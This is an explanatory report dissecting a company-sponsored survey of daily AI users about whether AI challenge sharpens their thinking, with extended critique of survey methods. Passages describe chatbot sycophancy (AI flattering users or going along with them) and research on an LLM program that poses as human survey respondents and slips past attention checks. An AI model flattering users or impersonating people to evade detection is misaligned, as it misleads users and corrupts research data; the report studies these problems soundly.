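# The Vesela survey of daily AI users and whether AI use sharpens judgement

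## What did the Vesela survey ask, and what did it find?

The Vesela survey is a poll of 800 adults in the United States who use AI chatbots or assistants every day in their personal lives, outside work. Gray Sky AI, the company behind the conversational AI Vesela, published the results under the product's name in November 2026. The questions covered how people think AI affects their judgement, learning and decisions. Respondents whose AI had challenged them were more likely to say their thinking had become sharper. Those who had handed AI many everyday tasks were more likely to say they had skipped learning something because AI could do it. Both results bear on the unsettled question of whether regular AI use leaves people better or worse at thinking for themselves.

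Daily AI users are still a minority of Americans, though a fast-growing one. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots and that roughly one in four do so daily. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports that polling by the research group Epoch AI and the firm Ipsos put the share who use AI at least six days a week at 8% in March 2026 and 19% in August. If those numbers are right, at least 11 in every 19 near-daily users in August were not using AI that often in March. Gray Sky AI ran its survey in September, so many of the people it could reach had probably made AI a daily habit only recently. This matters when interpreting respondents' descriptions of how their thinking has changed since they started.

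### Who ran the survey, and how

Chase Chick, a licensed counselor, is the founder and chief executive of Gray Sky AI. The company presents Vesela as an AI for guided dialogue, in which the AI asks questions and gives hints before or instead of answering. A finding that people benefit when an AI challenges them is therefore also an argument for using Vesela. The company's stake in this finding makes it important to see exactly how it obtained the figures, though it doesn't justify dismissing them.

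The company collected the answers in September 2026 through Pollfish, an online survey platform. Lagonsin (2026), in *Vesela survey finds daily AI use can sharpen judgement*, reported the results on 26 November for ChannelLife, a news site for technology resellers. That article appears to be the only public account of the survey. Gray Sky AI's own report and questionnaire do not seem to be available. Lagonsin credits the report to the conversational model, which may mean that the AI wrote it, or only that the company released it under the product's name.

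Only personal use counted towards eligibility, so someone who used a chatbot all day at work but never at home would not have qualified. This limits the survey to uses people choose for themselves, whereas at work an employer may choose the tool and set the task. The survey covers whether users feel that AI has sharpened their judgement, which decisions they have begun to involve it in, and whether heavier use is associated with less learning.

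### The published figures

Lagonsin gives nine percentages. Four of them describe parts of the sample, and the other five appear to describe all 800 respondents.

| Group | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Daily AI users whose AI had challenged them, or had led them to reconsider something by asking a question | Their thinking had become sharper since they started using AI | 76% |
| Daily AI users whose AI had not challenged them | The same | 48% |
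| People who had handed AI six or more everyday tasks | They had skipped learning something because AI could do it | 58% |
| The "lightest users" | The same | 22% |
| All respondents | They bring AI into personal decisions, for example about a job offer, moving house or trouble with someone close to them | 70% |
| All respondents | They had used AI for something involving another person in their life | 73% |
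| All respondents | AI had gone along with them, and had not engaged them, when it was no help with a personal matter | 53% |
| All respondents | They want AI to help them work through a decision without telling them what to do | 63% |
| All respondents | They would want a teenager in their life to use an AI that gives quick answers | 19% |

All nine are self-reports, not test results or records of behaviour. For some questions, such as whether people want help without instructions (63% said they do), self-reports are the best evidence. But people can be mistaken about whether their thinking has become sharper, and Gray Sky AI relied on their own judgement. A researcher could check by giving people a set of reasoning problems when they start using AI and a comparable set a year later.

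The survey's main result is the 28-percentage-point gap between the 76% of challenged users and the 48% of unchallenged users who said they had become sharper. The definition of being challenged was broad, covering both an AI that disputed what the user had said and one that asked a question that made the user reconsider something. The second case already includes some effect on the user's thinking. Because nearly half of the users whose AI had never challenged them also said they had become sharper, most of the reported improvement in the challenged group could be something that daily users tend to report anyway.

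Lagonsin does not say how many of the 800 reported sharper thinking altogether, but the two percentages set limits on that number. If a fraction *c* of the sample had been challenged, and everyone else belongs to the unchallenged group, the overall percentage is 48 + 28*c*. That would be 62% if half the sample had been challenged, and about 73% if nine in ten had. Whatever the value of *c*, at least 48% of respondents believe their thinking has improved since they started using AI.

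The second comparison concerns what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe as using supports that reduce the work left to a person's own mind. Writing a shopping list is an example, and so is asking a chatbot to word a difficult email. Cash and colleagues note that people usually welcome the lighter load and greater reliability, but also worry that the habit will weaken their abilities. The worry is much older than chatbots. They trace similar concerns across many technologies and cite Nicholas Carr's 2008 article in *The Atlantic*, "Is Google making us stupid?", as one well-known expression of it.

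In the Vesela survey, people who had handed six or more everyday tasks to AI were more than two and a half times as likely as the "lightest users" to say that they had skipped learning something. "Lightest" seems to refer to the number of tasks, since everyone in the sample used AI daily. On that measure, someone who asks a chatbot about recipes thirty times a day might count as a light user. Lagonsin does not say how few tasks made someone one of the lightest users, or how people between the two groups answered.

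Chick draws a stronger lesson from the survey than this figure supports. Chick told Lagonsin that an ability left to AI for long enough "atrophies like an unused muscle". Atrophy means losing an ability one already had, but the survey's figure is about things people never learned. A respondent who let AI handle a spreadsheet formula, and so never learned to write one, belongs in the 58% without having lost anything. Whether that was a bad choice depends on whether the person will ever need to write the formula alone. None of the published figures covers skills that respondents once had and have since lost.

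The largest figures for the whole sample concern personal matters. If the same 800 people answered both questions, at least 43% involve AI in personal decisions and have also used it for something involving another person, because 70% and 73% cannot overlap by less than that. Both questions cover a wide range of conduct. Involving AI in a decision about a job could mean asking it to compare two pension plans or asking it whether to resign. Something involving another person might be a message of condolence or a plan to end a marriage. The survey shows that using AI for personal matters was common among daily users in September 2026. Lagonsin takes the 73% as a sign that AI use is "moving beyond factual queries into relationships and personal judgement", but a single survey cannot show a change over time.

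The 53% figure relates to sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic chatbot will tell someone who describes a quarrel that they were in the right, almost regardless of what they did. Tech Brew (2025) called this the "yes-man nature" of popular language models in an article about Slingshot, a company that had designed its therapy chatbot Ash to push back on users when the situation calls for it. Like Slingshot, Gray Sky AI treats an AI's willingness to challenge people as a selling point.

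The question behind the 53% asked only about occasions when AI had been no help with something personal, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots are sycophantic. It leaves out people whom an AI flattered and who came away satisfied, and sycophancy may do the most harm in those cases. It is also unclear whether the 53% is a share of all 800 respondents or only of those who could recall such an occasion. Lagonsin attributes the figure to respondents in general, but people whom AI had never let down would have had nothing to describe.

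The last two figures are about preferences, and they don't show what the remaining respondents want. If 63% want help with a decision without being told what to do, the other 37% might want a plain recommendation, or they might want AI to stay out of their decisions altogether. Lagonsin reads the 19% who would want a teenager to use a quick-answer AI as a sign that people prefer tools that demand more active thought. Some of the remaining 81% may well hold that view, but others may have given the same answer because they don't want the teenager to use AI at all.

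### The headline and the comparison behind it

According to the headline of Lagonsin's article, daily AI use can sharpen judgement. The summary line adds a comparison: "Frequent users were more likely to say AI sharpened their thinking". The published figures do not support this comparison, because the survey admitted only daily users and so had no infrequent users to compare them with. Gray Sky AI may have recorded how many times a day respondents used a chatbot, which would allow a narrower comparison among daily users, but Lagonsin reports no such figures.

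The comparison Lagonsin reports is between daily users whose AI had challenged them and daily users whose AI had not. An accurate headline would be something like "Daily AI users are likelier to report sharper thinking if their AI has challenged them". This is also closer to the argument Lagonsin attributes to Gray Sky AI, that how often people use AI matters less than whether it does their thinking for them or gets them to do more of it. The summary line presents a claim about how people use AI as one about how much they use it.

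The original headline has some basis, since at least 48% of these daily users believe their thinking has become sharper. But the survey measured only what they believe about their judgement, not whether it has changed. The summary line also includes the claim that AI can discourage "learning and independence". The 58% and 22% figures concern learning, but no published figure measures independence, which comes up in the article mainly in Chick's remarks.

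Even the corrected headline describes only a link between two answers and leaves open whether challenge was the cause. The usual way to establish a cause is a randomised experiment, which assigns people to conditions by chance so that later differences can be attributed to the condition. To test the Vesela claim, a researcher might recruit several hundred daily users and randomly assign each to spend a month with either an AI that questions its user's reasoning or an otherwise identical AI that does not. Everyone would then take the same test of judgement without the AI. Random assignment would make the two groups roughly alike at the start in how curious, educated and argumentative they were, and in traits nobody thought to measure. In the survey, however, people's group depended on which AI they chose and how they talked to it.

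### What remains unpublished

The public account of the Vesela survey leaves out the wording of the questions, the answer options, the sizes of the subgroups and the weighting, all of which readers would normally expect from a survey. For comparison, Ipsos (2026) published the results of its AI usage survey for Epoch AI question by question. In one question, Ipsos asked whether respondents had ever used an AI service to write or edit text, such as emails, documents and summaries. Respondents could answer yes, no or "I'm not sure", and Ipsos counted those who skipped the question separately. Of the 1,032 AI users, 59% said yes and 40% said no.

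With the question's exact wording, a reader could tell whether Gray Sky AI asked people how their thinking had changed or asked them to agree that it had become sharper. The two questions may well get different answers. The answer options and their counts would show whether people could choose "duller" or "no change", and how many did. A good part of the unchallenged group may have reported no change, which would be a much milder result than decline.

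The number of people each percentage represents depends on the size of the subgroup. The 48% represents 192 people if half the sample had never been challenged, but 24 if only 50 respondents had never been challenged. The same uncertainty applies to the "lightest users" and to those who had handed over six or more tasks. Lagonsin also does not mention whether Gray Sky AI weighted its results, or what population of daily users it would have weighted them to match. Weighting counts some respondents' answers more heavily than others' so that the sample matches the population in characteristics such as age and sex.

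## How much can these figures show?

### Who answered

Pollfish finds respondents in two ways. Some belong to online communities run by the company Prodege, where members earn points they can exchange for gift cards, discounts or donations to charity. Others are offered a survey while using one of hundreds of apps and websites. In phone apps, the offer often appears where advertisements normally do. The reward depends on the app or website, and may be a bonus in a game or access to premium content. In *8 Ways Survey Research is Better with Organic Random Device Engagement*, Rothschild and Konitzer call recruitment inside apps "random device engagement".

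The word "random" could mislead here, because the 800 respondents are an opt-in sample. They volunteered or came through apps and websites, rather than being drawn at random from the population. Who sees the offer depends on which apps people use, and who accepts it depends on whether they want the reward. Gallup explains that with such a sample, the pollster doesn't know what chance each person had of being included. Pew Research Center instead picks home addresses at random from a list of all US addresses and writes to the people who live there, as Courtney Kennedy, who oversees its survey methods, describes in the Center's *Q&A*. Because the Center knows the chances of selection, it can calculate how far a result is likely to fall from the true figure.

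Pollfish calls its own approach convenience sampling and argues that using many apps brings in a wide range of people. But the Vesela survey describes daily AI users who also answer surveys for points or game bonuses. They may spend more time on their phones than other daily users, or have more need of rewards such as gift cards. Nobody knows whether they also describe AI's effect on their thinking differently.

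Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three opt-in samples with three from panels that recruit at random. In all, 29,937 US adults answered the same questionnaire in the summer of 2021. The result should lower confidence in the Vesela figures for the whole sample, such as the 70% who involve AI in personal decisions. It matters less for the gap between 76% and 48%, because a sample can get both percentages wrong and still get the difference between them roughly right. If Pollfish's respondents overstate their own improvement by ten points in both groups, the gap stays at 28 points. The gap could be wrong if something about the respondents links their answer to one question with their answer to another.

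### Careless and false answers

Some people who take surveys for rewards make no effort to answer truthfully. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. It counted as bogus any respondent who took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, repeatedly gave written answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. Between 4% and 7% of interviews from the opt-in sources were bogus, compared with 1% in two panels that recruited people through randomly chosen addresses.

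These respondents tended to give positive answers rather than random ones, even when the answers seemed inconsistent: 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, and 84% approved of the Obamacare health law. Some wrote "Great product" whatever the question was, apparently assuming they were doing market research. Removing all these respondents lowered the share of the opt-in panel who thought the country was heading in the right direction by two points. That is a small change, but Kennedy and colleagues were measuring single percentages. They note that other researchers had found bogus answers can also distort the relationship between answers to two questions, and both of the Vesela survey's main results are such relationships.

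Pollfish says it removes people who rush, people who give the same answer to question after question, duplicates and bots, and that it includes questions to check attention. In Kennedy and colleagues' data, such checks missed most bogus respondents. 84% passed a question that told them which answer to choose, and 87% passed a check for speed. On an older page, Pollfish warned that members of conventional online panels rush through surveys to get rewards such as cash and airline miles. Points for gift cards seem open to the same objection, although Pollfish now argues that Prodege's members do more than take surveys and that this reduces bias.

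The survey also admitted only people who said they used AI daily, so less frequent users had a reason to lie to earn the reward. In a randomised survey experiment by University of Pennsylvania researchers, payment led people to lie about whether they qualified, but offering more money did not lead to more lying, according to Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility*. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* puts the share who misled the researchers at 10% to 23%. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2016) reports four studies on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk in which people misstated details such as their demographics and the products they owned in order to qualify.

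When few people qualify for a survey, a small number who lie to get in can make up a large share of the sample. Suppose Pollfish shows the survey to 100 adults, of whom 25 use AI daily, in line with Pew Research Center's estimate for the country. If all 25 say so, and 5 of the other 75 falsely say the same, then 5 of the 30 people who get in, or a sixth of the sample, are not daily users. Daily AI users are not an especially bad case, since the proportion would be far higher for a rare group such as beekeepers. But people who lied to get in are also less likely to answer the later questions honestly.

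Pew Research Center has found large errors in opt-in polls. In a 2022 experiment, it asked opt-in respondents whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said they did, though the true share is close to zero. A separate opt-in poll in December 2023 reported that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Center put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. As Kennedy's *Q&A* explains, opt-in polls do badly on rare behaviours and on young adults, but often come close to random ones on what adults as a whole think about a topic. The published Vesela figures don't cover anything as rare as holding a submarine licence.

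### Answers written by AI

A respondent may also be a program. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). It ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the best. Before each survey, Westwood gave the program an invented age, income, education and home state, and it kept a record of its answers so that later ones would be consistent. It imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. It failed 10 of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Completing a survey cost about five cents, so a survey paying $1.50 would leave a profit of about $1.45.

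In one of Westwood's experiments, the program took part in a replication of a study on whether Americans are more willing to support a military strike on a country that is not a democracy. It usually guessed what the researchers expected to find, and its answers fitted that expectation much more closely than people's answers had. The difference in support between strikes on democracies and on non-democracies was about 22 percentage points larger than in the original experiment. In a survey like Vesela's, which asks whether an AI has challenged the respondent and then whether the respondent's thinking has become sharper, such a program could probably guess what an AI company hoped to hear. Answers based on that guess would create a relationship between being challenged and reporting sharper thinking, whereas ordinary careless answers tend to weaken one.

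Westwood does not contend that such programs dominate online panels. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that it is much easier for a program to complete a survey from a link than to go undetected in a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. Two of these five critics disclose ties to the survey platform Prolific. Their argument is good for platforms that keep such histories, but weaker for surveys offered to people in the middle of a game. Westwood considers surveys that recruit passing internet users in this way the most exposed to such programs.

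Estimates of how often AI answers online surveys disagree. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably had not written. At a thirteenth company, Amazon Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16%. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check Prolific's detection tool. In October, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their own tests in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that humans rarely failed and AI programs often failed. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk, and was about 20%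 for a panel from the survey company Qualtrics.

Some of those failures will have come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers, so these are not exact counts of programs. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that the suspect answers could change a result. They asked everyone how ethical it was to use AI to complete a survey, and the ratings were much more favourable in the responses that failed the tests. AI-generated answers may be an especially serious problem in surveys about attitudes to AI.

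Pollfish was not one of the seven platforms, and its rate could lie anywhere in that range or outside it. In *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) now asks pollsters to disclose the number of human responses from each source of respondents. Lagonsin reports a total of 800. The numbers who came through Prodege's communities and through apps are unpublished, as are the steps Gray Sky AI took to confirm that the respondents were human.

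People are probably still a larger worry than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman that traced many apparent bots to people in other countries who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money. Who or what gave the false answers makes little difference to the Vesela figures, but it does matter whether those who falsely said yes to one question also did so on the next.

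### The sponsor's interest

Both of the survey's main results suit Gray Sky AI, which promotes guided dialogue as the alternative to an AI that does the thinking for its users. A sponsor with such an interest can affect a survey without being dishonest, because it chooses the topic, words the questions and decides which results to put in a press release.

For *71% of Americans Say AI Has Made Their Thinking Lazier* (2026), the card game website Solitaire Bliss surveyed 1,499 Americans who use AI regularly. More said they felt foggier (36%) than sharper (28%), and the report recommended a game of Spider Solitaire to clear the head. In the Vesela survey, at least 48% said they had become sharper. Both companies may have reported their respondents' answers accurately, but they asked different people different questions, and each published a headline that helps sell its product.

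There is no sign that Gray Sky AI invented or altered any answers, but its commercial interest gives readers reason to want all the results. If the company asked 30 questions and released only the nine most appealing results, for example, readers would want to see the other 21 before deciding what daily AI users think.

### Could the gap be chance?

Even a perfectly honest random sample differs a little from the population it comes from. The usual way to allow for this is to calculate a margin of error for the difference between two groups:

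margin = 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 0.76 and 0.48, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The square root gives the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between random samples. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the observed difference gives a range that would contain the true difference in about 95 of every 100 samples. Gray Sky AI has not published the group sizes, but calculating the range for several possible sizes shows how much they affect it.

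| Challenged | Not challenged | Margin on the 28-point gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | ±6 points | 22 to 34 |
| 640 | 160 | ±8 points | 20 to 36 |
| 750 | 50 | ±14 points | 14 to 42 |

None of these ranges comes near zero. The margin of error would reach 28 points only if the unchallenged group shrank to about a dozen people. The gap in the second comparison, 58% against 22%, is similarly unlikely to come from sampling error alone. Even with only 50 people in each group, the margin would be about 18 points, half the 36-point gap.

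Chance would not explain the gap even if the company had compared many pairs of questions and published only the biggest difference. With groups of 640 and 160, the gap is more than six standard errors wide, while the largest of a hundred purely random differences would usually be around two and a half or three standard errors.

These calculations use a formula that assumes random sampling, which Pollfish does not do. Pew Research Center's *Variability of survey estimates* explains that a margin of error for an opt-in sample must rest on assumptions about what other samples recruited the same way would look like. Survey researchers disagree about whether to publish one. AAPOR changed its position in 2015, and AAPOR (2016) allows such figures if the pollster describes the model behind them and how it checked the assumptions. At AAPOR's May 2026 conference, Langer (2026) still quoted an AAPOR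 statement that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading".

Dominitz and Manski (2024) make a broader criticism, which applies to random samples too. The usual margin of error covers only chance differences in who is sampled, not other errors such as false answers or the absence of people who never take surveys. They want pollsters to report a total margin of error that includes both kinds. Nobody could calculate one for the Vesela survey from the public figures. The ±6 or ±8 points are best taken as a minimum, enough to show that chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

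### From a link to a cause

If the gap is not due to chance, being challenged by an AI is only one possible cause. Whether people can judge changes in their own thinking is a separate problem, because the gap could have other causes even if every respondent judged perfectly.

Cause and effect might run the other way. A chatbot's answer depends on how the request is phrased. Someone who types "I'm going to take the job, help me write the acceptance" will probably get an acceptance letter, while someone who types "I'm inclined to take the job, what am I missing?" is asking for objections. A person whose thinking has become sharper for some other reason, perhaps a demanding course or a new job, may start asking the second sort of question, and the AI would then challenge them more because their thinking had already improved.

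A confounder is a third factor that affects both of the things being compared and so can produce a link between them. One possible confounder here is a lifelong habit of reflection, since reflective people may prompt more challenges from an AI and also be readier to notice, or believe in, their own progress. Another is the amount of use. The survey's condition seems to cover any challenge the user could recall, so people who have had more conversations are more likely to meet it. If an AI challenges its user in one conversation in a hundred, someone who has had 50 conversations has a 39% chance of having been challenged at least once, and someone who has had 500 has a 99% chance. The person with 500 has also had far more practice at other skills that AI use might build, such as putting a problem into words.

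Liking AI could have the same effect. An enthusiast may remember an ordinary follow-up question as a thoughtful challenge and also credit AI with sharpening their mind. Age, education, the choice of chatbot and the kind of problem people bring to it might matter too. Some confounders could instead make the survey understate the benefit of challenge. For example, if an AI mostly challenges people who reason badly, the challenged group would have contained weaker thinkers from the start.

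The wording is also a problem, because a question from the AI counted only if it had led the user to reconsider something. Someone who remembers reconsidering can easily point to that as an example of having become sharper. People whose AI asked just as many questions could end up in the unchallenged group if they ignored them all.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI systems put the same questions to all 800 respondents. Half are receptive and reconsider something, and 76% of them say they have become sharper. The other half dismiss the questions, and 48% of them say they have become sharper. The survey would then show exactly the published gap, even though AI had treated every respondent the same way. This would be like testing whether gym classes work by comparing people who got something out of a class with everyone else.

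### How yes-saying could produce the gap

Some people agree with survey statements regardless of their content, even when answering in good faith. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Pew Research Center says people tend to answer positively when they have no opinion or are confused or unsure, and that agree/disagree questions are known for this problem. Many people might never have considered the question "Has your thinking become sharper since you started using AI?" before taking a survey.

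The effect on a comparison between two questions can be surprisingly large. Imagine that half of the 800 respondents say yes to any question with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.4. Each person's answers are independent, so saying yes to the question about challenge has no influence on the answer about sharper thinking. These are the numbers one would expect:

| Respondents | Say AI challenged them | Of these, say they are sharper | Say it did not | Of these, say they are sharper |
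|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 who say yes with probability 0.9 | 360 | 324 | 40 | 36 |
| 400 who say yes with probability 0.4 | 160 | 64 | 240 | 96 |
| All 800 | 520 | 388 (75%) | 280 | 132 (47%) |

The result is 75% against 47%, close to the published figures, without any causal link between challenge and sharper thinking. Frequent yes-sayers make up 69% of the group that reports being challenged and only 14% of the group that doesn't, so comparing the groups mostly means comparing frequent yes-sayers with other respondents.

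This example illustrates what could happen, using probabilities invented to fit. Replacing them with 0.85 and 0.45 gives 71% against 54%, a gap of about 18 points. In general, the gap equals the variance of people's yes-probabilities divided by *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average probability. In the table, each half lies 0.25 from an average of 0.65, so the variance is 0.25², or 0.0625, and dividing by 0.2275 gives 0.27, or 27 points. Because the distance from the average is squared, halving it would cut the gap to about 7 points. People would therefore have to differ a great deal in their tendency to say yes for this to explain the whole Vesela result.

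Some evidence suggests that it does not differ that much. If respondents answered every question with these probabilities, about 65% would say yes each time, but the published figures for the whole sample range from 19% to 73%. Respondents evidently paid some attention to Gray Sky AI's questions. The comparison is rough because the question behind the 19%, about what AI a teenager should use, may have offered a choice of answers rather than just yes or no.

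Kennedy and colleagues' highest rate of bogus respondents was 7%. In the worst case, all of them would say yes to everything. If half of the sincere respondents reported being challenged, and 48% of sincere respondents reported sharper thinking whether challenged or not, 55% of the challenged group would report sharper thinking, 7 points more than the unchallenged group. For that share to reach 76%, about 37% of the sample would have to say yes to everything. That is close to the failure rate Zhang and colleagues found at Mechanical Turk, but far above what they found elsewhere.

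The effect of yes-saying also depends on the sizes of the groups. If only one in ten sincere respondents had been challenged, that same 7% of people saying yes to everything would make up more than two-fifths of the challenged group and raise its figure to 70%. Such a low rate seems unlikely because the survey defined challenge so broadly. Yes-saying probably explains part of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Publishing the sizes of the two groups would considerably narrow the range of possible effects.

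### Skipped learning and the number of tasks

In the second comparison, 58% of those who had delegated at least six tasks said they had skipped learning something, compared with 22% of the lightest users. People who delegate more tasks have more occasions to skip learning something, and the question seems to have asked only whether they had ever done so. This is a simpler explanation for the gap than heavy delegation making people less willing to learn.

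Suppose every task a person hands over carries the same 11.6% chance of skipped learning, for light and heavy users alike. Each task then has an 88.4% chance of no skipping, so the chance of skipping at least once over *k* tasks is 1 − 0.884ᵏ, which is 22% for two tasks and 58% for seven. The heavy users in this example skip more in total, which might matter to someone worried about lost learning, but they are just as willing to learn on each task as the light users.

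As before, the 11.6% is chosen to fit, and the conclusion depends on how many tasks the lightest users had handed over. If they had handed over one, the chance of skipping learning would be 22% per task, and people with seven tasks should reach 82%. The actual 58% would then mean that heavy users skipped learning less often per task than light users did. If the lightest users had handed over three, the prediction for people with seven would be 44%, and the actual 58% would suggest that heavy users were more willing to skip learning. Without knowing who counted as lightest, we cannot tell whether heavy users are more or less inclined to learn.

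Yes-saying could contribute here too, possibly more than in the first comparison. If Gray Sky AI counted tasks by giving people a list to tick, each tick is a yes answer. On a list of eight tasks, with the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, about 95% of those ticking six or more would be frequent yes-sayers. Comparing them only with the people who ticked fewest would separate the two kinds of respondent almost completely.

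This comparison is stronger than the first in one respect. Respondents themselves gave AI as the reason they skipped learning, so the causal claim does not rest only on a difference between groups. People can be wrong about their reasons, but someone who decided against a spreadsheet course because a chatbot writes the formulas probably knows that this was why. Admitting this is also mildly embarrassing, so enthusiasm for AI is a poor explanation for the answer.

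### Data that would separate the explanations

Each of these explanations predicts something different about the answers, and some of the predictions need no new survey.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Being challenged makes people feel sharper | The gap remains among people who use AI equally often and for similar purposes, and the challenge comes before the reported improvement |
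| Sharper people invite challenge | The improvement comes first, and AI challenges people mainly when they ask it to |
| Amount of use lies behind both | The gap shrinks among people with about the same number of past conversations |
| The two questions overlap | The gap shrinks when the first question asks only what the AI did, without asking whether the user reconsidered |
| Yes-saying | People who report being challenged also say yes more often to questions that have nothing to do with it |
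| Every task carries the same chance of skipped learning | The share who have skipped something rises with the number of tasks roughly as 12%, 22%, 31%, 39%, 46%, 52% and 58% |

Gray Sky AI could test for yes-saying with the answers it already has. If yes-saying explains both comparisons, people who say they have become sharper should also be more likely to say they have skipped learning something. If enthusiasm for AI explains the first comparison, they should be no more likely than others to say they have skipped learning, and perhaps less likely. The company could also publish the share who had skipped learning for each number of tasks. A smooth curve like the one in the table would support the simple explanation, while a sudden jump at six tasks would count against it.

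A few small changes could improve a second survey. It could let people choose between "sharper", "duller" and "no change", in an order that varies from person to person, so that nobody could simply agree with everything. It could include a claim that almost nobody can truthfully make, as Pew Research Center did with its question about submarines, and show how the gap changes when the people who make that claim are excluded. It could also ask how many things people had skipped learning, and divide that by the number of tasks.

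The order of events is harder to establish. Surveying the same people in March and again in September would show whether those whose AI challenged them in between were more likely to report improvement than others who had given the same answers in March. With users' permission, the company could count challenges in the conversations themselves, which would avoid errors of memory and most of the error from people tending to say yes to questions about challenge. It would also show who had asked to be challenged. But it would not account for reflective people talking to AI differently from everyone else.

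## What do other surveys of AI users find?

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed the same people in March and September 2026 and compared their answers with records of their Claude use. The Vesela survey did neither. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. Gray Sky AI makes a similar argument about thinking. But Anthropic's main measure of how people use AI covers habit and control rather than challenge, and the users it surveyed felt slightly less capable in September than in March.

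### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March, and 624 of them answered again in September. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, describes the respondents as active users with paid accounts, so the study largely missed people who had tried Claude and given up. Anthropic has an interest in finding that its customers are doing well, but it is also the only organisation that could have matched their answers to their usage records.

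The questionnaire scored each person out of five for life satisfaction, capability (confidence in their own skills), self-knowledge (knowing what they think and how they reach decisions) and relationships. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a long summary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), lists some of the statements behind the scores. In March, 74% of users said they relied on their own judgement when making decisions, and 90% said they knew why they held their opinions. Neither figure changed significantly over the six months.

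That is the closest any of these surveys comes to tracking independent judgement over time, and it suggests that judgement neither improved nor declined markedly. But many of the users had probably been using AI for some time before March, so their first answers would already reflect any early change.

Intentionality is Anthropic's term for using AI deliberately and controlling how much one uses it. In March, 86% of respondents said using AI was a considered choice and 76% said they could control how often and how much they used it, but 38% said they sometimes turned to it out of habit when they had no real need. The average intentionality score held steady until September, although agreement with the statements about choice and control fell.

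Someone can score highly on intentionality without an AI ever challenging them. For example, a person who opens Claude only to get spreadsheet formulas is using it deliberately. A link between intentionality and wellbeing is therefore not direct evidence that challenge sharpens thinking.

### Amount of use and manner of use

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* that active minutes, active days, number of conversations and length of membership on Claude.ai had almost no relationship to any of the four scores. Even the heaviest users did not score noticeably lower, but the top 1% of the 2,192 people is only 22. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is a guess, the margin of error on an average for 22 people is about 0.3 points. The heaviest users could therefore be somewhat worse off without the study detecting it.

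People who spent more time on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives and rated their capabilities slightly higher. Income may explain part of this, since people who earn more can more easily afford heavy use and may also be happier with their lives.

Amount of use may still have an effect despite the weak results for it. Anthropic's records cover only Claude, so they miss its customers' use of other chatbots. The study also compares only active users, heavier with lighter. Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study, published in January, in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to experience moderate depression. Both results could be true if the difference lies between daily users and everyone else.

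An experiment gives a stronger reason for doubt. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after that group resumed using AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, and some reported asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given it. Such an effect could be hidden in Anthropic's data if, for example, the people who use Claude the most also have busy jobs and many colleagues.

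Intentionality was more clearly related to wellbeing. Its correlation was 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two scores have in common, which is about 13% for intentionality and self-knowledge and 3% for intentionality and life satisfaction.

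The main Vesela result can also be expressed as a correlation. For two yes-or-no answers, the correlation is the gap between the groups multiplied by √( *c*(1 − *c*) / *p*(1 − *p*) ), where *c* is the share of people who had been challenged and *p* is the share of all respondents who reported sharper thinking. If half the respondents had been challenged, the 28-point gap (76% against 48%) corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29. With 640 challenged and 160 not, it is about 0.25. The two companies therefore found links of roughly similar strength, although the gap in percentages looks far more striking than a correlation of 0.29.

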